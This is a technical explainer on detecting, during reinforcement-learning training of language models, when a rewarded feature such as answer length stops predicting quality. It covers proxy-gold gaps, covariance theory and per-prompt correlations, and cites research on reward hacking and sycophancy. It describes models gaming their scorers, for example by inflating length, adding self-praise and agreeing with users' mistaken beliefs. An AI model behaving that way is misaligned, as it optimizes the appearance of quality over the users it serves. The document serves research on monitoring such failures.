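# How to detect, during training, that a rewarded feature no longer predicts response quality

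## What it means for a rewarded feature to stop predicting quality

Most language models go through reinforcement learning near the end of training. The model answers many prompts, an automatic scorer grades the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer substitutes for a judgment that would be impractical to collect millions of times, usually that of a careful reader. It is imperfect and tends to reward surface features, such as length, headings, and a closing line about the answer's thoroughness, along with substance. The model then produces more of whatever was rewarded, including those surface features.

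Rewarding length may do no harm at first, since an answer can be long because it covers more of what the user asked. It becomes harmful when the model keeps adding words that contribute nothing and the scorer still rewards them. Researchers treat this as a form of reward hacking and usually trace it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a usual sequence in which high scores go with real quality early in training, and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score later. The practical problem is to notice the change during the run, while somebody can still stop it, repair the scorer or return to an earlier version of the model.

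### The training loop and its vocabulary

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common version of this training loop, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents it for the company's open-source training library. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt in a batch, and the scorer gives each response a number. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's *advantage*. For example, if four answers to one prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and score 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The update makes the two longer answers more likely and the two shorter ones less likely. The calculation uses only the scores, so the update is the same regardless of why the longer answers scored higher. The program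 also saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at particular training steps. Anyone with a checkpoint can later sample new responses from it.

The score in this loop is the *proxy reward*. It may come from a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer), from another language model acting as judge, or from a rule. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, the manual for a related algorithm, includes a simple example of a rule that counts tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write), so "blue." earns 2 points and "in the sky." earns 4.

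A *gold judgement* is the more trusted measure that the proxy stands in for, such as the rating of a reader who has checked every claim in the answer. This measure can also be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold judge because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A *feature* is any measurable property of a response, such as its word count.

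*KL divergence* measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses that the trained model produces. For example, if a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, one short and one long, and training raises the probability of the long one from 20% to 80%, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. Many training runs subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

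*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. Its numerator is the sum, over all responses, of one quantity's deviation from its mean times the other's. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. If careful readers gave the four answers above gold scores of 3, 5, 4 and 6, the correlation between length and gold would be 0.8, with the longer answer scoring higher in every pair but one.

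### Length, before and after

Length is initially a reasonable sign of quality. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that extra tokens can improve an answer's coverage and justification, though they can also raise scores without a matching gain in quality. Reward models learn to associate length with quality from their training data, where longer responses are over-represented among the ones annotators chose, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The same paper cites an experiment in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. A reward model that ignored length altogether would therefore be less accurate, at least on the answers people had already compared.

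Training then changes the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, later growth in length tends to consist of repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by GRPO against a reward model. On the chat benchmark Alpaca-Eval, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard-Auto, another chat benchmark, its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8.

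In the second result, most of the extra thousand tokens seem to have added nothing to quality, even though this was the benchmark where quality went up. A parallel run with the same reward model, in which the reward shrank as answers got longer, reached 85.9 with only 1,377 tokens. These scores come from the start and end of training, so they don't show when the added words stopped helping.

### Three events that share a name

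Writers on reward hacking use much the same words (decoupling, divergence, breakdown) for three different events.

In the most familiar sense, a rewarded feature stops predicting quality when the mean proxy reward rises while the mean gold score stays flat or falls. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise, peak and then decline as the proxy kept climbing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising proxy and falling gold score as the working sign of trouble, and adds that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows this flat pattern, with accuracy climbing steeply on the training tasks while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as occurring only when the trained model does worse than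 the model it started from, so a run can be well past its best checkpoint and still not count as reward hacking.

The choice of gold measure matters at least as much as the definition. When Weng and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a quality reward alone, its creative-writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6, while its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. So in a single run, the average reward rose together with one gold measure and diverged from the other. Units matter too, because a proxy that equals gold plus a constant (Wahi's example) shows a permanent gap yet ranks every answer correctly. The useful *proxy–gold gap* is therefore the difference between the proxy's gain and the gold measure's gain since the start of training, on a common scale.

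Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective over the behaviour of the starting policy. Optimization can break that correlation. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people drive. A controller trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

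Weak agreement between a proxy and quality is not alarming in itself, though. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as quality does, the correlation is only about 0.7, but each extra point of proxy reward still predicts half a point more quality on average.

Finally, responses with more of a single rewarded feature may no longer tend to get higher gold scores, though the proxy still rewards the feature. This report calls that *decoupling*. Length can decouple while the proxy score as a whole stays informative because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* observes, reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some signal about quality.

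None of the three events implies another. The invented numbers below show a starting checkpoint and three alternative later ones. At each checkpoint, the model writes four answers to the same prompt, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words in that order.

| Checkpoint | Proxy scores | Gold scores | Mean proxy | Mean gold | Correlation, proxy and gold | Correlation, length and gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
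| Start | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 4, 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the averages diverge | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the scores stop agreeing | 6, 4, 10, 8 | 5, 7, 6, 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Only length stops predicting gold | 7, 4, 5, 10 | 8, 4, 4, 8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The averages can diverge while the correlations stay the same. Suppose all four answers now open with a line of self-praise, which adds three points of proxy reward and subtracts one point of gold reward. Because every answer changes by the same amount, their order and both correlations stay the same, so monitoring correlations alone would miss the fall in quality.

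A proxy's scores can stop agreeing with readers' judgments even when longer answers are still generally better and still tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.6 between length and score). For example, the proxy gives a 300-word answer a 10 and a 200-word answer a 4, although readers slightly preferred the shorter one. Across the whole group, disagreements like this cancel out the cases where the proxy and readers agree.

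In the last row the two middle answers contain a mistake. The proxy catches the mistakes, so it tracks gold closely, but it also adds a point for every hundred words. Length now earns reward and predicts nothing, and a team that checked only the overall agreement would see it improve on the starting value. (Four answers are of course far too few to estimate a real correlation.)

One precaution is to require two signs at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset of hacking using both a reward gap and the prevalence of the shortcut.

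### What the reward and KL charts leave out

People who run this kind of training have tended to watch two curves, mean reward and KL divergence. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends looking at these first and keeping KL divergence between 0 and 10. All three events are defined by gold scores, which neither curve includes. For example, proxy scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 appear on the reward chart as their mean, 4.5, whether readers gave those answers 3, 5, 4 and 6 or 6, 5, 4 and 3, the reverse of the proxy's ranking.

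KL divergence has a different defect. It measures how far a model has moved, but not in which direction. The model with two possible answers moved by 0.83 whether or not the long answer was the better one. Gao and colleagues note that a model can drift in ways that raise KL without changing either proxy or gold, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only a little. They also found that gold peaked at about the same KL for two sizes of model when the optimization method was fixed. A team that had measured gold throughout one run might therefore use KL to make a rough forecast for a similar run, but the forecast would depend on the gold labels from the first.

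The other metrics that Hugging Face lists for GRPO include the spread of rewards, the randomness of the model's word choices, and the minimum, mean and maximum length of responses. None of them measures quality independently. The program logs KL only when the KL penalty is nonzero, and the default is zero. When the rewarded feature is length, the length metrics show how much of it the model produces. In the Qwen3-4B run, they would have shown answers getting longer on the training prompts, but not whether the extra words were worth reading.

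*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that the training metrics, by construction, cannot show this failure, and that production teams frequently skip the gold evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint. The paper doesn't give a figure for how often this happens. A final evaluation can show that quality fell, and grading the saved checkpoints afterwards can show when. But by then the team has used the compute, and the model has been rewarded for the feature throughout the run.

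Someone therefore has to collect gold judgements during training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a rising proxy as only a hypothesis about quality, and advises tracking its relationship with an independent quality signal on a fixed reference sample. With a frozen reward model, the prompts should stay fixed but the responses must come fresh from each checkpoint, because rescoring old responses would always give the same correlation. Each check uses up labels, so the statistical method matters.

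There are three main ways to turn those labels into an alarm. Checkpoint correlations measure, at each saved step, how strongly the feature still correlates with gold scores among responses to the same prompt. Feature-matched pairs compare two responses to the same prompt that are nearly equal in the feature, such as length, so any difference in quality must come from something else. Change-point tests look for a step in the run where the level or slope of the proxy–gold gap shifts by more than noise would explain.

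## Theory: why the covariance of reward and quality foretells the peak in quality

Gold labels from a checkpoint can show both how good the responses are now and whether more training will help. The second use relies on the *covariance* between proxy reward and gold score, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. In an idealized model of training, the covariance at a checkpoint equals the rate at which further optimization changes the mean gold score, so quality rises while the covariance is positive and peaks where it crosses zero.

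### The derivation for one prompt

Fix a prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, and let P(y) and G(y) be that response's proxy and gold scores. Idealized training reweights every response according to its proxy score:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λP(y)) / Z(λ)

Dividing by Z(λ), the sum of the numerators, makes the probabilities add to one. The number λ measures optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

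This formula maximizes a standard training objective, the mean proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any distribution μ, the objective equals log Z(λ)/λ minus KL(μ‖π_λ)/λ. Only the KL term depends on μ, and it reaches its minimum of zero when μ equals π_λ.

Now raise λ slightly. The logarithm of π_λ(y) is log π₀(y) + λP(y) − log Z(λ), and the derivative of log Z(λ) is the current mean proxy score, E_λ[P]. Each probability therefore changes at the rate

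dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · (P(y) − E_λ[P])

Responses that score above the current mean become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by G(y) and adding up over all responses gives

dE_λ[G]/dλ = E_λ[G·P] − E_λ[G] · E_λ[P] = Cov_λ(G, P)

For a numerical check, suppose four equally likely answers have proxy scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 and gold scores of 3, 5, 4 and 6, respectively. The covariance of the two scores is 1.0, so λ = 0.1 should add about 0.1 to the mean gold score. Directly reweighting the answers raises that mean from 4.50 to 4.60.

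The same formula works for any property of a response. Replacing G with P gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the reward curve keeps rising regardless of quality. Replacing G with length shows that answers grow longer while longer answers score higher. A constant added to the proxy drops out of the formula, so the constant error that Wahi describes does no harm.

If the proxy is a weighted sum of features, its covariance with gold is the same weighted sum of each feature's covariance with gold. Length's covariance with gold can therefore fall to zero, or turn negative and lower quality, while accuracy and relevance keep the total positive. Mean gold peaks only when the whole sum reaches zero. If length is the only feature the proxy rewards, this happens when length's own covariance reaches zero.

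*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this reasoning to models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward and less common on the others, as the sign of the initial covariance predicts.

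### Many prompts

A training run covers many prompts without changing how often each one comes up, so mean gold across all prompts changes at a rate equal to the average of the within-prompt covariances. Shapira and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the start of training: if this average is positive for some behaviour, a small enough amount of optimization makes that behaviour more common.

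Pooling responses across prompts can give a covariance with the opposite sign from the covariance within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has two answers with proxy scores 2 and 4 and gold scores 5 and 4, and another has two answers with proxy scores 6 and 8 and gold scores 8 and 7. Within each prompt the covariance is −0.5, so training lowers quality on both. Yet the pooled correlation is +0.71, because both proxy and gold scores are higher on the second prompt. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives a similar covariance formula for optimization that reweights prompts instead of responses. Differences between prompts matter in that setting but not in ordinary training, which doesn't change how often each prompt appears.

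Averaging correlations instead of covariances can also mislead, because a prompt whose answers differ widely in quality contributes more to the change in mean gold score. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, so under the same idealized reweighting, a prompt contributes its correlation times the standard deviation of its gold scores.

### A worked example with length

Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. (This allows a few negative lengths, which are harmless here.) The proxy is L, and gold is 4L − L², so quality rises up to 200 words and falls after that.

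Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(λL) changes its mean, μ, but not its spread. Here the mean rises by 0.25 for each unit of λ. Mean gold is 4μ − μ² − 0.25, and its covariance with length is (4 − 2μ) · 0.25. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the standard deviation of length, 0.5, and the standard deviation of gold, √((4 − 2μ)² · 0.25 + 0.125).

| Mean length, in words | λ | KL from the start | Covariance | Correlation | Mean gold |
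|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| 180 | 3.2 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 3.71 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.75 |
| 240 | 5.6 | 3.92 | −0.20 | −0.75 | 3.59 |

The correlation falls well before gold does. By 180 words it has dropped by almost half, though the model is still improving and has made 96% of the available gain. Between 180 and 240 words the correlation falls by 1.24, while mean gold rises slightly and then ends 0.12 lower. Mean gold is nearly flat around its peak, so a team watching only that would see little change there. The covariance falls steadily through the same point.

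A falling correlation is thus an early warning, not evidence that quality has already dropped. The shape of the gold curve determines how early the warning comes. In this example the covariance falls linearly with length, so two checkpoints would be enough to predict the peak, but it may not fall linearly in a real run.

The covariance can also miss a decline that happens between checkpoints. The earlier line of self-praise adds three points to the proxy reward and takes one point off the gold score. If a fraction p of answers contain it, independently of their other merits, it contributes −3p(1 − p) to the covariance, which is −0.75 when half the answers contain the line and zero when none or all of them do. If the line spreads from no answers to all of them between two checkpoints, only the mean gold score shows the decline.

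### What a good correlation at the start guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a score initially correlates with the true reward, but optimizing it leaves the model worse than it was at the start. Their formal definition uses a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. A score is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. It is *hackable* if a policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the base policy.

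For a single prompt, a positive r means that gold must rise at first under exact reweighting. Gold need not rise when r is pooled over many prompts. In the two-prompt example above, r is 0.71, but training lowers gold from the first step. In both cases, r alone gives no information about how gold changes later in training.

In an invented example, 49.95% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are bad (proxy 0, gold 0), another 49.95% are good (proxy 1, gold 1), and the remaining 0.1% are exploits that score 10 on the proxy and 0 on gold. The correlation between proxy and gold starts at 0.84. Mean gold rises from 0.50 to 0.57 at λ = 0.4, then falls to 0.06 at λ = 1, where 92% of answers are exploits. The KL divergence at λ = 1 is 6.1, which is within the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face recommends.

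The proof by Laidlaw and colleagues adds what is missing, a limit on how far the policy has moved. With standard deviations σ taken under the base policy, they show that

(gain in gold) / σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here χ² (*chi-squared divergence*) is the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from the trained model, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An exploit that has become 922 times as likely adds 922 times its current probability to the χ² average, but only about 6.8 times that probability to the KL average. The paper's main argument for penalizing χ² instead of KL is that a χ² penalty discourages amplifying rare responses much more strongly.

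In the exploit example, χ² is 1.7 at λ = 0.4, and the formula guarantees a gain in gold of at least 0.071; the real gain is 0.074. At λ = 1, χ² is about 850, and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.447; the real loss is 0.443. So the bound is informative here, provided that the correlation r is right. But a sample of 500 starting answers has a 61% chance of containing no exploits. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the bound would predict gains that don't occur.

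The paper's experiments give stronger evidence for using regularization than for choosing χ² over KL. In the language-model test, which used a larger reward model as the gold judge, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the KL result's variation across random seeds. In a simulation of insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or χ². Penalizing changes in the policy's actions with KL gave −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. Penalizing changes in both its actions and the situations it reached gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ². The distinction between actions and situations disappears for single-turn chatbots, because the model doesn't choose its prompts.

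*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition and optimizes for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation.

### Whether there is only one peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem relevant to whether quality could recover with further training after the covariance turns negative. The paper studies methods that choose among a model's responses without changing the model. *Best-of-n* draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Soft best-of-n* also draws n responses but picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score.

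The theorem describes each response by its proxy score and makes three assumptions:

- Raising the pressure θ makes higher scores relatively more likely, all along the scale. (For any two scores, the probability of the higher divided by that of the lower must strictly increase with θ.)
- The rate at which log-probability changes with θ is continuous in the proxy score and strictly increases with it.
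- Gold is bounded and never negative.

According to the paper, mean gold changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which the paper calls "reward grokking"), or fall steadily. Best-of-n and exact exponential reweighting both satisfy the assumptions.

The conclusion is too broad, however, because the proof applies a theorem about fixed functions to a function that changes with θ. In one counterexample, lengths are still normally distributed and gold is 1 + sin(πL), so quality peaks at 50, 250 and 450 words. All three assumptions hold, but as mean length grows from 100 to 150, 250 and 350 words, mean gold falls from 1.00 to 0.71, rises to 1.29, and falls back to 0.71.

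If the average gold score of responses with a given proxy score has a single peak along the proxy scale, then the mean gold score has at most one peak as pressure grows. The quadratic length example meets this condition. This holds for each prompt separately, but not always for the average over prompts, because averaging several single-peaked curves can produce more than one peak.

For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues find that the gold score peaks where its covariance with the proxy's percentile is zero. For best-of-n, their condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the gold score and the logarithm of that percentile. The covariance to watch therefore depends on how the method shifts probability, even when the proxy is the same. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves these equations using scored responses from the starting model. One experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses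 each, about ten million in all, which was feasible because the gold judge was itself a reward model.

A peak is not inevitable either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision problems. True reward fell from an earlier high in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and the proxy and the true reward each have a direction in that space. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises true reward until the path meets a face of the solid. The path must then follow the face, and moving in this new direction may lower true reward.

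### Where real training departs from the formula

Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO, a widely used relative of GRPO, are designed to approximate exact reweighting when run close to convergence. Live runs often stop well before convergence. A local version of the formula does not require it. A small exponential reweighting of any checkpoint, however it was reached, changes mean gold in proportion to the covariance of reward and gold at that checkpoint. If there is a KL penalty, the reward in this covariance is the reward after the penalty. Ordinary gradient updates, however, are not exponential reweightings.

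*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out how a gradient update differs from exact reweighting in a simplified model. Exact reweighting changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage (here, its score minus the current mean). In the simplest case, where responses share no features, a gradient update changes a response's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) by its advantage times its current probability. The logits of common responses therefore change much faster than those of rare responses with the same score. The rate of change in mean gold is then a sum that weights each response's product of deviations by its probability squared, whereas the covariance weights it by the probability itself.

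The two sums can have opposite signs. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time (proxy 6, gold 4), an excellent one 20% of the time (proxy 6, gold 9), and a poor one 20% of the time (proxy 1, gold 4). The covariance is +1, so exact reweighting would raise quality. The probability-squared sum is −0.04, so a gradient update lowers it slightly. The first two answers have the same proxy score, but the update mostly reinforces the mediocre one because the model already gives it more often.

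Rare exploits also spread more slowly than the formula suggests. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards have a negligible effect over a fixed stretch of training if the responses that receive them are improbable enough. How improbable they must be depends on the length of training, with the maximum probability shrinking exponentially as training gets longer. An exploit found in one answer in a thousand might therefore do nothing for most of a run and then spread to most answers.

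A real language model also shares its parameters across responses and prompts, so reinforcing one answer changes others. The sign of the covariance is still a sensible forecast of whether gold will rise or fall in the next stretch of training, particularly when the covariance is far from zero. When it is near zero, the sign can't pinpoint the step at which gold peaks.

### How much optimization a proxy can support

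Theory from 2026 also addresses how much pressure a proxy can bear before it needs checking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate this to M, the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model. In their model the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in gold can't exceed

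σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Extra KL is useful only until K reaches roughly log(pM), when the information in the comparisons runs out. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 0.7 units of KL.

The experiments testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and smaller proxy reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score under best-of-n was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M gave 0.803 and M gave 0.571. The results are therefore better evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for the square root of the logarithm. The experiments used best-of-n and direct exponential reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a model against the proxy.

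*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about far more capable agents. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that fully optimizes a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than one that acts at random, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities does better than random.

This kind of budget can help a team decide when to start collecting gold labels more often. It has to be measured again for each algorithm, because different optimization methods use very different amounts of KL for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues found.

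## Computing the conditional correlation at a checkpoint, and what distorts it

The covariance of reward and gold score predicts whether more training will raise quality, but it combines the effects of every feature the scorer rewards. To learn whether one feature, such as length, still predicts quality, a team needs the *conditional correlation*, which is the correlation between the feature and the gold score among responses to the same prompt. This correlation is simple to compute but harder to interpret, because it can fall for several reasons other than decoupling and can stay high after the feature has stopped helping.

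### From responses to a slope and a correlation

1. Choose a set of prompts that the model never trains on, and keep it for the whole run.
2. At each checkpoint, sample several responses to every prompt, always with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure the features of each response, such as its word count and number of headings.
4. Get a gold score for each response from graders who see neither the proxy score nor the checkpoint number.
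5. For each prompt, subtract the mean feature value from every response's value, and do the same with the gold scores.
6. Compute a slope and a correlation from the resulting deviations.

Let d be a response's deviation from its prompt's mean feature value, and e its deviation from its prompt's mean gold score. Summing over all responses to all prompts,

slope: b = Σde / Σd²

correlation: r = Σde / √(Σd² · Σe²)

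The slope has units, for example gold points per hundred words. The correlation has none.

Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe the same statistic for psychology experiments in which each participant supplies several measurements. Here, prompts replace participants. With N prompts and k responses to each, the estimate has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. A hundred prompts with eight responses each give 699. With one response per prompt, every deviation is zero, so the correlation can't be computed.

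To hold a second feature h fixed as well, take the three within-prompt correlations among f (the feature of interest), g (gold) and h. The *partial correlation* is

r_fg·h = (r_fg − r_fh · r_gh) / √((1 − r_fh²)(1 − r_gh²))

and the slope on f with h held fixed is

b_f·h = (σ_g / σ_f) · (r_fg − r_fh · r_gh) / (1 − r_fh²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the within-prompt deviations. For several covariates, an ordinary multiple regression on the centred columns does the same job, once somebody corrects the degrees of freedom for the prompt means.

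### Why each prompt needs its own mean

Hard questions tend to draw long answers and low scores. *DLER* (2025), a study of length penalties, reports that answers were much longer on prompts where all 16 attempts failed than on prompts where all 16 succeeded. (Part of that gap arose because answers that ran past the length limit scored zero. *SortedRL* (2026) also mentions this cause of lower scores for long answers.) Pooling all the responses therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of question difficulty, as in this invented example.

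| Prompt | Words | Gold score | Words, minus prompt mean | Gold, minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 7 | −100 | −1 |
| Easy | 200 | 9 | 0 | +1 |
| Easy | 300 | 8 | +100 | 0 |
| Hard | 500 | 2 | −100 | −1 |
| Hard | 600 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Hard | 700 | 3 | +100 | 0 |

The raw columns have a correlation of −0.82 and a slope of −1 point per hundred words, which looks like severe decoupling. The centred columns have a correlation of +0.50 and a slope of +0.5. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It also happens in real data. In a visual search experiment that Bakdash and Marusich reanalysed, reaction time and accuracy had a correlation of +0.38 in the pooled data and −0.41 within participants.

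*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the paradox in a model trained to answer medical questions. An AI judge scored the answers against a checklist, with most of the weight on items that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. In the pooled data, answers that satisfied more of the checklist seemed to have as many false claims or fewer, because hard prompts produced both low checklist scores and many errors. After subtracting each prompt's mean, the researchers found a correlation of +0.20 between satisfying the "contains something" items and the number of false claims.

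Mahmoud and colleagues, however, averaged each prompt's values across eight checkpoints, with one answer per prompt at each. Subtracting those means removes the effect of prompt difficulty but keeps any trend that the two quantities share over training. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100, 200 and 300 words and gold scores of 4, 5 and 4 at an early checkpoint, then 400, 500 and 600 words and scores of 6, 7 and 6 at a later one. Length doesn't predict gold score at either checkpoint, but if a single mean is used for all six answers, the correlation is +0.79. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, answers nearly tripled in length during training, so much of the +0.53 correlation between length and the "contains something" items may come from the shared trend. A checkpoint-by-checkpoint monitor has to subtract each prompt's mean at each checkpoint, so it needs several responses per prompt every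 time.

Many training loops already produce several responses to each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes batches of 128 prompts with 16 responses each, and its length adjustment compares only responses to the same prompt, to avoid penalizing problems that need long answers. Computing the conditional correlation in such a loop requires adding only the gold scores.

### When the answers become more alike

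Training often makes a model's answers more uniform. If they are all nearly the same length, length can't account for much of the difference in their quality, and the correlation falls even though an extra hundred words would help as much as before. Psychologists who study entrance exams call this *range restriction*. An exam can predict which applicants will do well, yet correlate weakly with grades among the admitted students because they all scored high.

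The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose gold equals a constant plus b times the feature plus random scatter, and neither b nor the scatter changes. If the feature's standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its former value, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This formula is the inverse of a standard correction, Thorndike's Case 2, which is given in R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*. With r = 0.50 and u = 0.4, the new correlation is 0.225. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives a real example using the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between their scores was 0.66 in the full sample and 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT, whose SAT scores had 51% of the original spread. The formula predicts 0.41 for that group.

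The table compares range restriction with real weakening of the link between length and quality.

| | Standard deviation of length | Slope, points per 100 words | Standard deviation of gold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 100 words | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Later, answers more alike | 40 words | 1.0 | 1.78 | 0.225 |
| Later, length matters less | 100 words | 0.4 | 1.78 | 0.225 |

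The two later checkpoints can be told apart by the slope and the spread of length, but not by the correlation or the spread of gold scores. A monitor should therefore report the slope, the feature's spread and the correlation together at every checkpoint. The slope estimate becomes less certain as the answers converge in length. In the middle row, its standard error is 2.5 times what it was at the early checkpoint, for the same number of responses. If every answer had the same length, grading more of them would not show whether longer answers would be better.

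Convergence of this kind is common but not inevitable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning started from an early and a late stage of pretraining. The model from the early stage ended up writing almost only long responses, while the model from the late stage still wrote a mixture of long and medium ones.

Reporting the three raw numbers is safer than using Thorndike's correction to produce a single corrected correlation. The correction requires a straight-line relation, even scatter, and selection on the feature alone, but training selects on everything the scorer rewards. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the correction on school test data that broke these conditions. Even when 70% of the cases stayed in the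 sample, the corrected correlation was off by as much as 37%. In one of six data sets, it was nearly always worse than the uncorrected one.

Selecting responses by their proxy score distorts the correlation more. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* illustrates this with 1,000 applicants whose two test scores are unrelated. Among the 20% with the highest totals, the two scores have a correlation of −0.71, because an applicant who did badly on one test could reach this group only by doing well on the other. A team that sends only its highest-reward responses to graders will create the same pattern, since a short answer that earned a high reward must have had other merits. Length will then seem to predict poor quality, whether or not it does. The graders should therefore get a random sample. For the same reason, the proxy score should not be one of the covariates, because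 holding it fixed is like comparing applicants with equal totals.

### Curves, mixed prompts and ceilings

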